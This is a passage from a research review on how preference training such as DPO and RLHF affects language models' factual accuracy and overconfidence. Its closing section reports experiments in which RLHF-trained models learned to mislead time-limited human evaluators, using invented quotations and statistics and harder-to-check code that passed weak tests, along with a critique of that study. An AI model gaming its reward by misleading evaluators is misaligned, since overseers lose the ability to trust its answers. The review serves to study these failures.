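| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
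| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | – | – | 11.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | – | – | 30.0% |

Standard DPO raised the rate in five models and lowered it in two, while the helpfulness score given by GPT-4o-mini rose in all seven. This is weaker evidence of a trade-off than those counts suggest, because the average rate over the seven models barely moved, from 22.0% to 22.1%, and several of the changes are small. Every rate is a multiple of 0.2%, as it would be with 500 test prompts. With that many prompts, the increases in Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B could easily be chance. The increases in Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-2B are probably real, and so is the much larger fall in Qwen3-8B.

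The repair has two steps. The first, label flipping, swaps the labels in pairs where the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual. All other pairs keep their labels, including those where both answers are hallucinated.

The second step adds a margin to pairs with a factual winner and a hallucinated loser. Let $m$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the winner over the loser. Standard DPO minimizes $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, and the repaired version minimizes

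$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

where $\Delta h$ is 1 for these pairs and 0 for all others, and $\lambda$ is 100 in the main runs. In standard DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, the pull of such a pair falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.05 once $m$ reaches 30. The margin keeps it at 0.999, so the pair goes on pulling at almost full strength until $m$ approaches 100. Factual differences thereby outlast differences of other kinds.

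Flipping alone is the informative test because it changes only the order of the misordered pairs. Chaduvula and colleagues tried it on five models, and the rate of hallucinated answers fell in all of them. Standard DPO had raised the rate in four of the five, and flipping brought each of those down to at most 0.2 points above its starting rate. In this dataset, labels that favoured the false answer can therefore account for the whole increase. The experiment doesn't show how common such labels are in ordinary preference data. The researchers balanced the mixture of factual and hallucinated answers before they flipped any labels, so their version of standard DPO may have trained on more misordered pairs than usual.

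Both steps together gave the lowest rate in four of the five models. For Gemma-2-9B, the rate was slightly lower with flipping alone. Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 9.8% before any training to 11.6%, which was still lower than with standard DPO. In a separate comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, half of the data gave the same rate as all of it (1.2%), while a quarter gave 5.0%.

Chaduvula and colleagues also tried training without the 10,000 pairs in which both answers were hallucinated. They argue for keeping these pairs because Qwen2.5-14B's hallucination rate was three times as high without them (2.4% against 0.8%). But the case for keeping them is weak, because four of the five models tested, including Qwen2.5-14B, had higher average factuality scores without them.

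### One model as teacher and examiner

GPT-4o-mini labelled the training answers and also scored the finished models, so a chatbot that learns its preferences will score well whether or not those preferences favour accurate answers. Chaduvula and colleagues compared a sample of its factuality scores with human ratings and found a correlation of 0.8, which suggests the scores are reasonably reliable in ordinary cases.

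The score may reflect more than factual accuracy. Under the labelling instructions, GPT-4o-mini had to mark an answer as hallucinated if it was vague, incomplete or unverifiable, even if nothing in it was false. In the scoring step, one reply went along with a user's request to invent an expert who would explain how to break an agency's encryption. GPT-4o-mini gave it 1 out of 10 for factuality, on the grounds that it promoted illegal acts, and gave a refusal 9. The "hallucination rate" on this test set may therefore partly measure compliance with harmful requests, which would help explain why Qwen3-8B's rate before any training was 42.4% here and only 1.7% on AlpacaEval.

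On the researchers' own test set, the repair also raised helpfulness above both the starting model and standard DPO for all seven chatbots. The changes were much smaller on AlpacaEval, which wasn't used in training. There, standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in six of the seven models, mostly by a percentage point or less, while helpfulness rose in only one, stayed level in two and fell in four. Compared with the starting models, the repair lowered the hallucination rate in four cases and raised it in three. For Qwen3-8B, it raised hallucinations and lowered helpfulness. The repair's large gains on the first test set are real by GPT-4o-mini's criteria, but they carried over only weakly to AlpacaEval.

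On the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, which uses no AI judge, Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50.0% to 47.2% after standard DPO and rose to 58.5% after the repaired version. The fall is 14 questions out of 500 and might be chance. The rise is too large to be chance, and it is the best evidence that the repair improved more than GPT-4o-mini's judgments of the answers.

### Losses that begin with imitation

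SFT alone lowered Qwen2.5-14B's TruthfulQA score from 50.0% to 37.1%, a much larger drop than standard DPO caused. SFT on factual answers only lowered the score almost as much, to 39.3%, and standard DPO after that raised it to 45.2%.

Li and colleagues found a similar division between the training stages. They trained three Pythia models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama 7B on about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. They applied SFT on the winning answers to each model, followed by either PPO or DPO. Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA fell in every case, by 25% on average, and SFT accounted for most of the fall.

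The 25% drop is relative, so a model that started at 40% would end at 30%. The models are small and old, and random guessing would score 20% to 25%. Some of the loss may reflect a poorer grasp of the multiple-choice format after training on conversations, rather than newly learned misconceptions. Li and colleagues also report no win rate, so their experiment can't show that win rates rose while accuracy fell.

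The same training raised the share of stereotyped statements the models agreed with from below 40% to above 80%, again mainly through SFT. Li and colleagues suspect that the helpfulness data trains models to agree with whatever a user asserts. If so, the data could also lead them to accept the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

In *FLAME*, too, precision fell more during SFT than during DPO. The pretrained Llama 2 70B, given five sample biographies to imitate, reached 53.1% precision with 13.5 false claims per biography. SFT lowered precision to 44.7% and doubled the number of false claims, and DPO lowered precision by another 2.4 points. The comparison somewhat favors the pretrained model because the sample biographies also kept its answers short.

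Preference optimization had not yet begun, so it can't explain all of this. Preferences still had some influence, because they helped determine which answers the models imitated during SFT. In Li and colleagues' data, these were the answers that people preferred, and in *FLAME* they were the best-rated human answers.

### Runs in which accuracy rose

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, report a gain in factuality rather than a loss. They compared several ways of training Llama 7B on the same mixture of instruction-following and safety data. The methods included DPO and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which learns from individual answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs. On prompts unlike the training data, DPO and KTO scored highest for factuality overall, and the SFT model generally scored lower than both.

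| Test | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts like the training data, factuality | 74.0% | 76.5% | 79.7% |
| AlpacaEval, factuality | 60.5% | 66.2% | 66.9% |
| Harder, multi-step instructions, factuality | 75.8% | 85.0% | 85.8% |
| Summaries without unsupported claims | 75.8% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| AlpacaEval, conciseness | 48.7% | 25.6% | 31.9% |

The first three rows show how often Llama 3.1 70B judged an answer more factual than a reference answer, or tied with it, rather than the share of claims that were true. Factuality is therefore a preference score from an AI judge, and its definition includes completeness as well as accuracy, so a longer answer could earn credit for detail that the judge didn't check. One of the study's examples asks how long it takes to paint a room. The reference answer is about 8 hours. The model's answer, 8 to 12 hours depending on the detail and the painter's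 skill, was counted as less concise and more factual.

Human annotators agreed with the judge's factuality verdicts 77.6% of the time, compared with 98.4% for its verdicts on whether a model had wrongly complied with a harmful request. With that error rate on factuality, a modest bias toward long answers could produce a five-point gain, and the DPO and KTO models did write longer answers.

The summaries provide a better test, because there a separate classifier looked for claims that the source text didn't support. DPO and KTO gained about five points over SFT when the models sampled their words freely, at a temperature of 1.0. At a temperature of 0.1, where a model nearly always picks its most likely word, all three scored 83%. A plausible reading is that preference training made unlikely and unsupported wordings rarer without changing what the model would say first. On AlpacaEval, too,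 DPO's lead over SFT shrank from 5.7 points to 1.4 at the lower temperature. (PPO's factuality scores differ by up to ten points between two of the study's tables, so they settle little.)

DPO also raised factual scores in *Empathy by Design* (2025), which aimed to make models warmer in conversations with people who care for patients. Scores for factual consistency rose by about 7% to 10% on average, even though the training didn't target facts. Llama 3.1 8B's empathy score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 at the same time. The factual measures included a language model's rating of correctness and an automatic test of whether one text follows from another. Neither counts false claims, but the result is a counterexample to the idea that a more pleasing manner must reduce accuracy. In a narrow field, winning answers may well be both kinder and better informed, in which case the covariance rule predicts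 that training on them will improve both warmth and accuracy.

In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), accuracy on reasoning problems rose after DPO, but the share of their own errors that the models flagged fell from 67.8% to about 45%.

### How much depends on the judge

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the judge and kept the rest of the training constant. They used online DPO, in which the model writes new answers throughout training and a judge labels them as they come. The same judge then measured the win rate against the SFT model. Accuracy was the average over standard multiple-choice benchmarks of science, reading and common sense.

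With a weak judge based on DeBERTa, a small language model from before the chatbot era, win rates often passed 90% while benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points. With a strong recent reward model from Skywork, win rates for Qwen3-1.7B stayed around 50% to 60%, and accuracy fell much less. This looks like over-optimization, where the model learns to exploit the judge and even a 90% win rate is weak evidence of what people would prefer.

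The accuracy losses also varied widely between runs. Training Gemma-2B with the DeBERTa judge lowered accuracy by 12 points on average. The standard deviation was 14 points because accuracy collapsed in some runs and hardly changed in others. Choosing pairs the model was uncertain about, instead of random pairs, prevented the collapses. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, this method preserved more accuracy but random selection produced a higher win rate, so some trade-off remained even with a capable judge. However, these benchmarks measure general ability, not fabrication.

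Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, tracked a similar tradeoff during training. They trained four models, with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, for five passes through the data and plotted length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval against average accuracy on ten benchmarks. Their method reached competitive or better win rates than DPO and preserved more of the starting models' accuracy. If two methods can reach similar win rates from the same preference pairs but lose different amounts of accuracy, part of the loss comes from the method rather than the preferences.

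The preferences themselves can also cause the problem. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) fitted a reward model to Reddit votes, counting a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment above it. They then used PPO to train six models against it, in one version with prompts from Reddit and in the other with prompts from an ordinary chat dataset. Truthfulness on TruthfulQA fell in both versions, so exposure to Reddit text can't explain the drop. With the ordinary prompts, toxic language became less common, but the humour benchmark used to measure the benefit rose by less than two points, so the models lost some truthfulness for very little gain in humour. This is an extreme case, because Reddit votes reward wit and agreement more openly than most preference data do.

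### The results side by side

In the table, "direction" refers to accuracy after preference training, compared with the model before it unless the entry names another comparison.

| Study | Models | Preference measure | Accuracy measure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | Win rate against SFT, judged by GPT-4 Turbo: 72.9% | FActScore precision; false claims per answer | More false claims on all three sets; precision down on two and up on one |
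| Chaduvula and colleagues | Seven chatbots, 1B–14B | GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness score: up in all seven on the main test set | Share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 for factuality | Worse in five, better in two; average unchanged |
| Li and colleagues | Pythia 1.4B–6.9B, Llama 7B | None | Multiple-choice TruthfulQA | Down 25% in relative terms, mostly from SFT |
| Yamamoto and Kawahara | A model trained further on new texts | None | Questions about those texts | No gain from standard DPO; up once correct losing answers stopped counting against the model |
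| Janiak and colleagues | Llama 7B | No overall win rate; conciseness down with DPO and KTO | AI judge's win-or-tie rate for factuality; classifier for summaries | Up with DPO and KTO; summaries up at high temperature and level at low |
| *Empathy by Design* | Several small models, including Llama 3.1 8B | Empathy score: up | Automatic scores for factual consistency | Up by about 7% to 10% |
| Oh and colleagues | Four models, 1.7B–7B | Win rate against SFT, by the training judge: up to more than 90% | Average over standard benchmarks | Down sharply in some runs with a weak judge; smaller losses or none with stronger ones |
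| Najafi and Fyshe | Four models, 135M–8B | Length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate | Average over ten benchmarks | Lower with DPO than with their own method |
| Scott and Roberts | Six models, 70M–8B | No win rate; humour benchmark slightly up | TruthfulQA | Down with both sets of prompts |

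## Measurements of confidence in wrong answers before and after training

Most of those accuracy measures would not show whether a model had become more confident in its wrong answers without giving more of them. This matters because software that sends doubtful answers to a person for checking works only if the model tends to assign low probabilities to its wrong answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that post-training (the stages after pretraining, including RLHF) made the model's calibration significantly worse on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The pretrained model was well calibrated, meaning that answers to which it gave a probability of 80%, for example, were right about 80% of the time. But the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, and TruthfulQA scores rose a lot after RLHF.

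### Counting the errors a model is nearly sure of

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 factual questions to five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They tested each model's base version, which has only had pretraining, and the instruction-tuned version its developer released for chat. The questions came from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which covers people, places and works, many of them obscure. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95.

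| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Increase | Change in all errors | Confident answers that were right, base | Confident answers that were right, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1× | +22% | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4× | +14% | 97% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7× | +22% | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0× | +24% | 97% | 89% |
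| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8× | +17% | 96% | 77% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after tuning, while total errors rose by less than a quarter. Confident correct answers also became 1.7 to 3.6 times as common, so tuning raised confidence in both right and wrong answers. However, a probability of 0.95 or more was a good sign that a base model was right, but a much weaker sign that a tuned model was.

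After tuning, Mistral-7B gave Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* with a probability of 0.992. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 98.6% were false, so faulty answer matching can't explain the increase in confident errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled new answers at a moderate temperature, Mistral-7B still repeated its confident error 68% of the time and Qwen3-8B 72%.

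The study's results conflict on whether tuning made errors more frequent. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in the main comparison but rose in a breakdown of the same questions by source. In that breakdown, Mistral-7B went from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. Confident errors increased throughout, but the size of the increase for Qwen3-8B was 35-fold in the main comparison and tenfold in a later one, so the exact multiples deserve little weight.

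### How much comes from the chat format

Base and tuned models usually receive different prompts. Here the base models received two sample questions with answers, while the tuned models received an instruction inside a chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's turn from the model's. Huang and colleagues also ran three tuned models without the template to find out how much the difference in prompts mattered.

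| Model | Base | Tuned, with template | Tuned, without template | Share of the increase that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

They conclude that changes to the models' weights account for most of the overconfidence, but the counts support only the weaker conclusion that the weights contribute. Without the template, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. But removing the template eliminated half of the increase for Mistral-7B and 85% for Llama 3. The plain prompt also left out the two sample questions, so it differed from the prompt the base models received.

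*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six base models with their tuned versions on the same MMLU prompt, to which the answer is a single letter. It reports expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting a model's probabilities into ten bands, finding the gap in each band between the average probability and the share of answers that were right, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the size of each band. Without a chat template, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and calibration error by 13.1 points. Adding the template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and calibration error by another 2.7.

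Accuracy rose and calibration worsened in all six models. This suggests that tuning makes models too sure of their answers even when it doesn't make them wrong more often, and it is better evidence for that than the tenfold increases are.

*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) distinguishes uncertainty about which answer to give from uncertainty about how to format it. Training a model to be sure of the format may also make it surer of the answer, which would explain why confidence rises after training.

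### Stage by stage

The tuned models had been through several kinds of training, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of preference optimization. To isolate its effect, Huang and colleagues used Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers released the model after every training stage. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

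| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Entropy of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
| SFT | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
| RLVR | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, and is zero when one token has all of it. SFT multiplied confident errors by 4.1, DPO by 2.4 and RLVR by 1.4. DPO caused the largest absolute increase, but preferences are not the only cause, since RLVR also raised confident errors without using them. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) points out that a right-or-wrong reward gives a confident wrong guess the same score as an abstention.

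The same comparison for Zephyr, a chatbot built on Mistral-7B, gave a stranger result. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT and then rose to 655 after DPO. Much of this probably comes from the way the study measures confidence, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$\bar p = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Big)^{1/T}$$

A one-token answer needs a probability of 0.95 to count as confident, but a four-token answer needs only 0.81 overall, because $0.95^4 \approx 0.81$. A four-token name therefore passes if the model is 82% sure of the first part and certain of the rest. Zephyr's wrong answers after DPO averaged 41 tokens, and at that length an overall probability of 12% is enough. But full sentences can also lower the average probability per token, because the model could easily have worded parts of them differently. Huang and colleagues explain the figure of 13 this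 way. Tülu's results are more reliable because its answers stayed at about three tokens before and after training.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured confidence without averaging over tokens. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. In a similar Mistral-7B series, the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated.

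One explanation for overconfidence after preference training is the change in loss function. Suppose a model is 70% confident on questions it answers correctly 60% of the time. Lowering that confidence would reduce the loss used in pretraining and SFT, so training tends to correct it. Preference losses instead reward a larger margin between the preferred and rejected responses, and contain no such correction.

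Other studies disagree about which training stage harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning harmed it and that RLHF afterwards changed little. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), further SFT after reinforcement learning repaired the calibration of a Qwen3-4B model. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, found that the result varied with the model, task and measure, but that the harm was consistent under stricter conditions. The effect of SFT probably depends on its data. The evidence that DPO harms calibration is more consistent, but it comes from few models.

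The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. In *Know When You're Wrong*, DPO lowered Qwen3-4B's calibration error because accuracy rose, but the model's confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For example, if a model were 90% confident in every answer and its accuracy rose from 60% to 80%, its calibration error would fall from 30 points to 10, but its confidence still couldn't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

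### Why DPO has no stopping point

Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the DPO loss. As in the previous section, let $m$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the winner over the loser. The loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, which equals $\log(1+e^{-\beta m})$, and its slope is

$$\frac{d}{dm}\log\big(1+e^{-\beta m}\big) = \frac{-\beta e^{-\beta m}}{1+e^{-\beta m}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

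The slope is negative for every finite $m$, so the loss keeps falling as the winner's lead grows, however large that lead already is. Huang and colleagues then consider a fact the model doesn't know. Both answers start with about the same small probability, so $m$ is roughly the log of the ratio between their current probabilities. They argue that the model, having no knowledge to draw on, lowers the loss by scaling up its final scores until the first token has a probability near 1 and an entropy near 0.

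The calculation is correct, but the conclusion about errors doesn't follow from it. The slope depends only on $\beta$ and $m$, so for the same values of each, a preferred answer gets the same push whether it is true or false. This fits the finding that confident correct answers also became more common.

The margin $m$ can also grow without the winner becoming more probable. Suppose a model gives 1911 and 1912 a probability of 1% each as the goalkeeper's birth year. If the probability of 1912 then falls to almost nothing, $m$ can reach 30 or 100 while the probability of 1911 stays at 1%.

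Nor does a slope that never reaches zero imply fast growth, because the push fades as the margin widens. If training could adjust $m$ directly, each doubling of the training time would eventually add only about 7 to it at $\beta = 0.1$. And the margin has no limit only if the data always favour the same answer. If one answer wins a share $p$ of repeated comparisons, the average loss is lowest at

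$$m = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is about 4 for $p = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Preference datasets often contain only one verdict per pair, so real training may lack this limit, but the cause is then partly the data.

The theorem also concerns pairs in the training data, and only one of the 22,267 test questions overlapped with those pairs. Any rise in confidence on the other questions must come from how training generalizes, which the theorem doesn't cover.

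### Ten passes through the data

To see what happens when DPO goes on for a long time, Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3,000 preference pairs for ten epochs (passes through the data). They compared standard DPO with a version that caps the margin:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\min(\beta m,\; M_{\max})\big), \qquad M_{\max} = M_0\,\exp\!\Big(-\gamma\,\frac{H}{\log|V|}\Big)$$

Once $\beta m$ reaches $M_{\max}$, widening the margin no longer lowers the loss, so the pair stops affecting training. $H$ is the starting model's entropy at the first token and $\log|V|$ is the highest entropy its vocabulary allows, so $M_{\max}$ is lower where the model was less certain. The main settings were $M_0 = 3.8$ and $\gamma = 1$.

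| Epoch | Standard DPO: accuracy | Standard DPO: confident errors | Capped DPO: accuracy | Capped DPO: confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 47.6% | 1,591 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 1,890 | 47.5% | 1,612 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 2,045 | 47.5% | 1,610 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 47.6% | 1,559 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 47.6% | 1,480 |

Between the first epoch and the eighth, standard DPO increased confident errors by 48% and all errors by about 7%. It therefore made errors both more frequent and much more certain. By the tenth epoch, confident errors had fallen somewhat, though accuracy and calibration kept getting worse. (Another table in the paper has different counts for some of the middle epochs, such as about 2,050 at epoch 3, but shows the same rise.)

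Huang and colleagues call this experiment a stress test. The model had already been tuned and made 1,615 confident errors before DPO began, so the first epoch added only 15. The strength of the KL constraint, set by $\beta$, also mattered. After one epoch, the model made 1,595 confident errors with $\beta = 0.2$, slightly fewer than at the start, and 1,701 with $\beta = 0.05$. DPO runs are usually much shorter than ten epochs, and in this experiment a short run did little harm.

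The cap kept accuracy steady and cut confident errors by 35% at the eighth epoch. It also preserved the model's MMLU score, which standard DPO lowered by about one point. Calibration error still rose, from 0.279 after one epoch to 0.363 after ten, compared with 0.410 under standard DPO. In single-epoch runs from four starting models, the cap reduced confident errors by only 2% to 11%.

Adjusting the cap to the model's uncertainty seems to add little over a fixed cap. For Mistral's vocabulary, entropies of 1 and 3 produce similar caps, about 3.5 and 2.8. In a pilot on 2,000 questions, there were 153 confident errors with standard DPO, 142 with a fixed cap, and between 138 and 143 with each of nine adjustable versions.

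Qwen3-8B is a problem for the theory. Its margins didn't grow out of control under DPO, and the cap made almost no difference. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model's high initial entropy, but their theorem predicts that margins will grow without limit when initial entropy is high. The cap worked on Mistral-7B, so limiting margins can help, but why margins grow in some models and not in others remains unexplained.

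The cap also conflicts with the repair by Chaduvula and colleagues, which keeps training on pairs with a factual winner at almost full strength until $m$ approaches 100. At $\beta = 0.1$, the cap stops this at 38 or sooner. Both repairs could still work as reported, because a model can make fewer errors while assigning higher confidence to those that remain. Combining them would probably mean allowing large margins only for facts the model has already learned and capping the rest.

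Some of the lost calibration is easy to recover. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an RLHF model looked badly miscalibrated until the researchers raised its temperature to 2.5, which largely fixed the problem on several tests. Raising the temperature to 2.5 divides the model's scores by 2.5, so a split of 96% to 4% between two answers becomes 78% to 22%. The order of the answers stays the same, so the fix works only if training has exaggerated the model's confidence without otherwise distorting it. The researchers warn that more intensive training might do damage that a temperature change can't undo.

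### Probability and wording

Most users see only a model's wording, not its token probabilities. Huang and colleagues asked models for only a name or a date, so their results don't show that tuned models sound more certain.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined how language models word their confidence. RLHF models used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while base models and models with only instruction tuning did the opposite. In the human preference data, annotators tended to reject expressions of doubt but didn't favour expressions of certainty. This matches the penalty that reward models give to hedges, and suggests that preference training makes chatbots sound surer mainly by removing expressions of doubt.

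A third measure is the confidence a model states when asked, which also becomes less well calibrated after tuning. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage, average calibration error was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned ones in chat format. Part of the problem is that models state higher confidence in an answer when it appears as their own. Presenting the same answer as the user's lowered the stated percentage by 18 points on average.

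Tuning therefore raises both internal and stated confidence, but the two are only loosely connected. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared them in 30 models. The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135, where 1 would mean they rise and fall together perfectly. It was slightly higher in tuned models (0.172) than in base models (0.118), but the difference could be due to chance. Tuned models' stated confidence was significantly worse calibrated than that of base models.

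A model's stated confidence can be much higher than the probability it assigns to its answer. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models stated a confidence 25 to 60 points higher than the average token probability of the same answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small tuned models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, even though their internal signals still carry information about which answers are correct. It also cites Miao and Ungar's finding that models encode calibration and stated confidence in unrelated directions of their internal activity. If so, capping DPO margins could make a model's probabilities better calibrated without making its wording less assertive.

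## Experiments that train models to persuade evaluators and audiences

People overlook many errors in assertive text, so training a model on their verdicts could make its errors more convincing without making them more frequent. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small models with RLHF and had people judge the answers each model gave before and after training.

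### Evaluators with a time limit

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (close to 4,000 words). Wen and colleagues kept two answers for each question, the right one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The other task used the APPS benchmark, and the model wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

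The researchers tried two reward models for the questions, a task-specific one trained on the judgments of people who had evaluated similar answers and arguments without a time limit, and a general one trained on about 39,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they replaced the reward model with a simple rule that gave full reward to any program that passed the two easiest tests. The rule imitated human evaluators, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Its verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.59, almost as strongly as two people's verdicts did with each other (0.63).

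After the model was trained with PPO, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Neither group knew which version of the model had produced an answer or program, and both earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
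|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly rose in any of the three experiments. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it compares how believable their errors were. In the first row, the final error rate of 58.5% is higher than the 50% expected from random guessing between two answers.

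The table also lets us estimate how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers, because an evaluator can err only by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. If correctness stayed exactly level, nearly all of the extra approval for programs went to wrong ones, as did about 8.4 of the 9.4 points under the general reward. Under the task-specific reward, evaluators accepted more wrong answers (an increase equal to about 11% of all answers) and fewer right ones (a decrease equal to about 5%), so training had also made the right answers slightly less convincing.

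Carelessness doesn't explain the increase in evaluators' errors. Readers used their full three minutes on both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540). Depending on the experiment, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more errors on the trained model's answers.

One question was about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals. The original model defended the wrong answer with general remarks about publishers' costs. The trained model defended the same answer with what looked like quotations from the passage, full of invented statistics about billions in economic gains. An evaluator accepted it because of the statistics. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original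 model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its clear structure made the error easy to find.

### A reward model that hadn't seen the passage

The question-answering results depend on how much of each passage the models received, which the paper doesn't mention. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward model received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage. The model under training saw only the opening of each passage, about 480 tokens or a tenth of the average length. They also had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to settle the question.

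When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward model, reward again rose while accuracy fell. Their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The pre-RLHF model that Wen and colleagues released already chose B 88.5% of the time. If the right answers are split evenly between the letters, a model that almost always gives the same letter scores about 50% however well it argues.

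This is roughly what the covariance condition predicts when a reward model's scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Training on those scores can still favour arguments that sound well supported.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model under training. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, because Llama 2 7B can't read texts that long. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the prompts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to 50%.

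The gain is large, but several things changed at once. The new prompts describe a check that marks whether each quotation matches the passage, and they tell the judge to distrust quotations that don't. That rule would make invented quotations, the tactic in the open-access example, much easier to penalize. Chandna and colleagues partly separated the causes by cutting the passages again and keeping the other changes. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so access to the text probably accounts for most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as reward rose, so the newer model or the new prompts must have removed the original decline.

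Some of the improvement may also come from the model learning to finish its answers. In the training curves, accuracy rises from 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, to 70%. Early in training, the model sometimes ran out of space before reaching a final answer. A model that could already choose well but often failed to finish would show a similar rise without having learned anything about the passages.

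The re-run covered one of the three experiments and had no human evaluators. It therefore shows that RLHF can raise accuracy on this task, but not that people would be misled less often. A model that is right 72% of the time might argue very persuasively in the 28% of cases where it is wrong.

### Whether the restriction was realistic

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the reward model's limited information was part of the design. They argued that human evaluators also lack complete information, and that judges in earlier experiments on AI debate hadn't read the whole story. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other ways to check an argument, and that the original paper presents its training as standard practice without describing the restriction.

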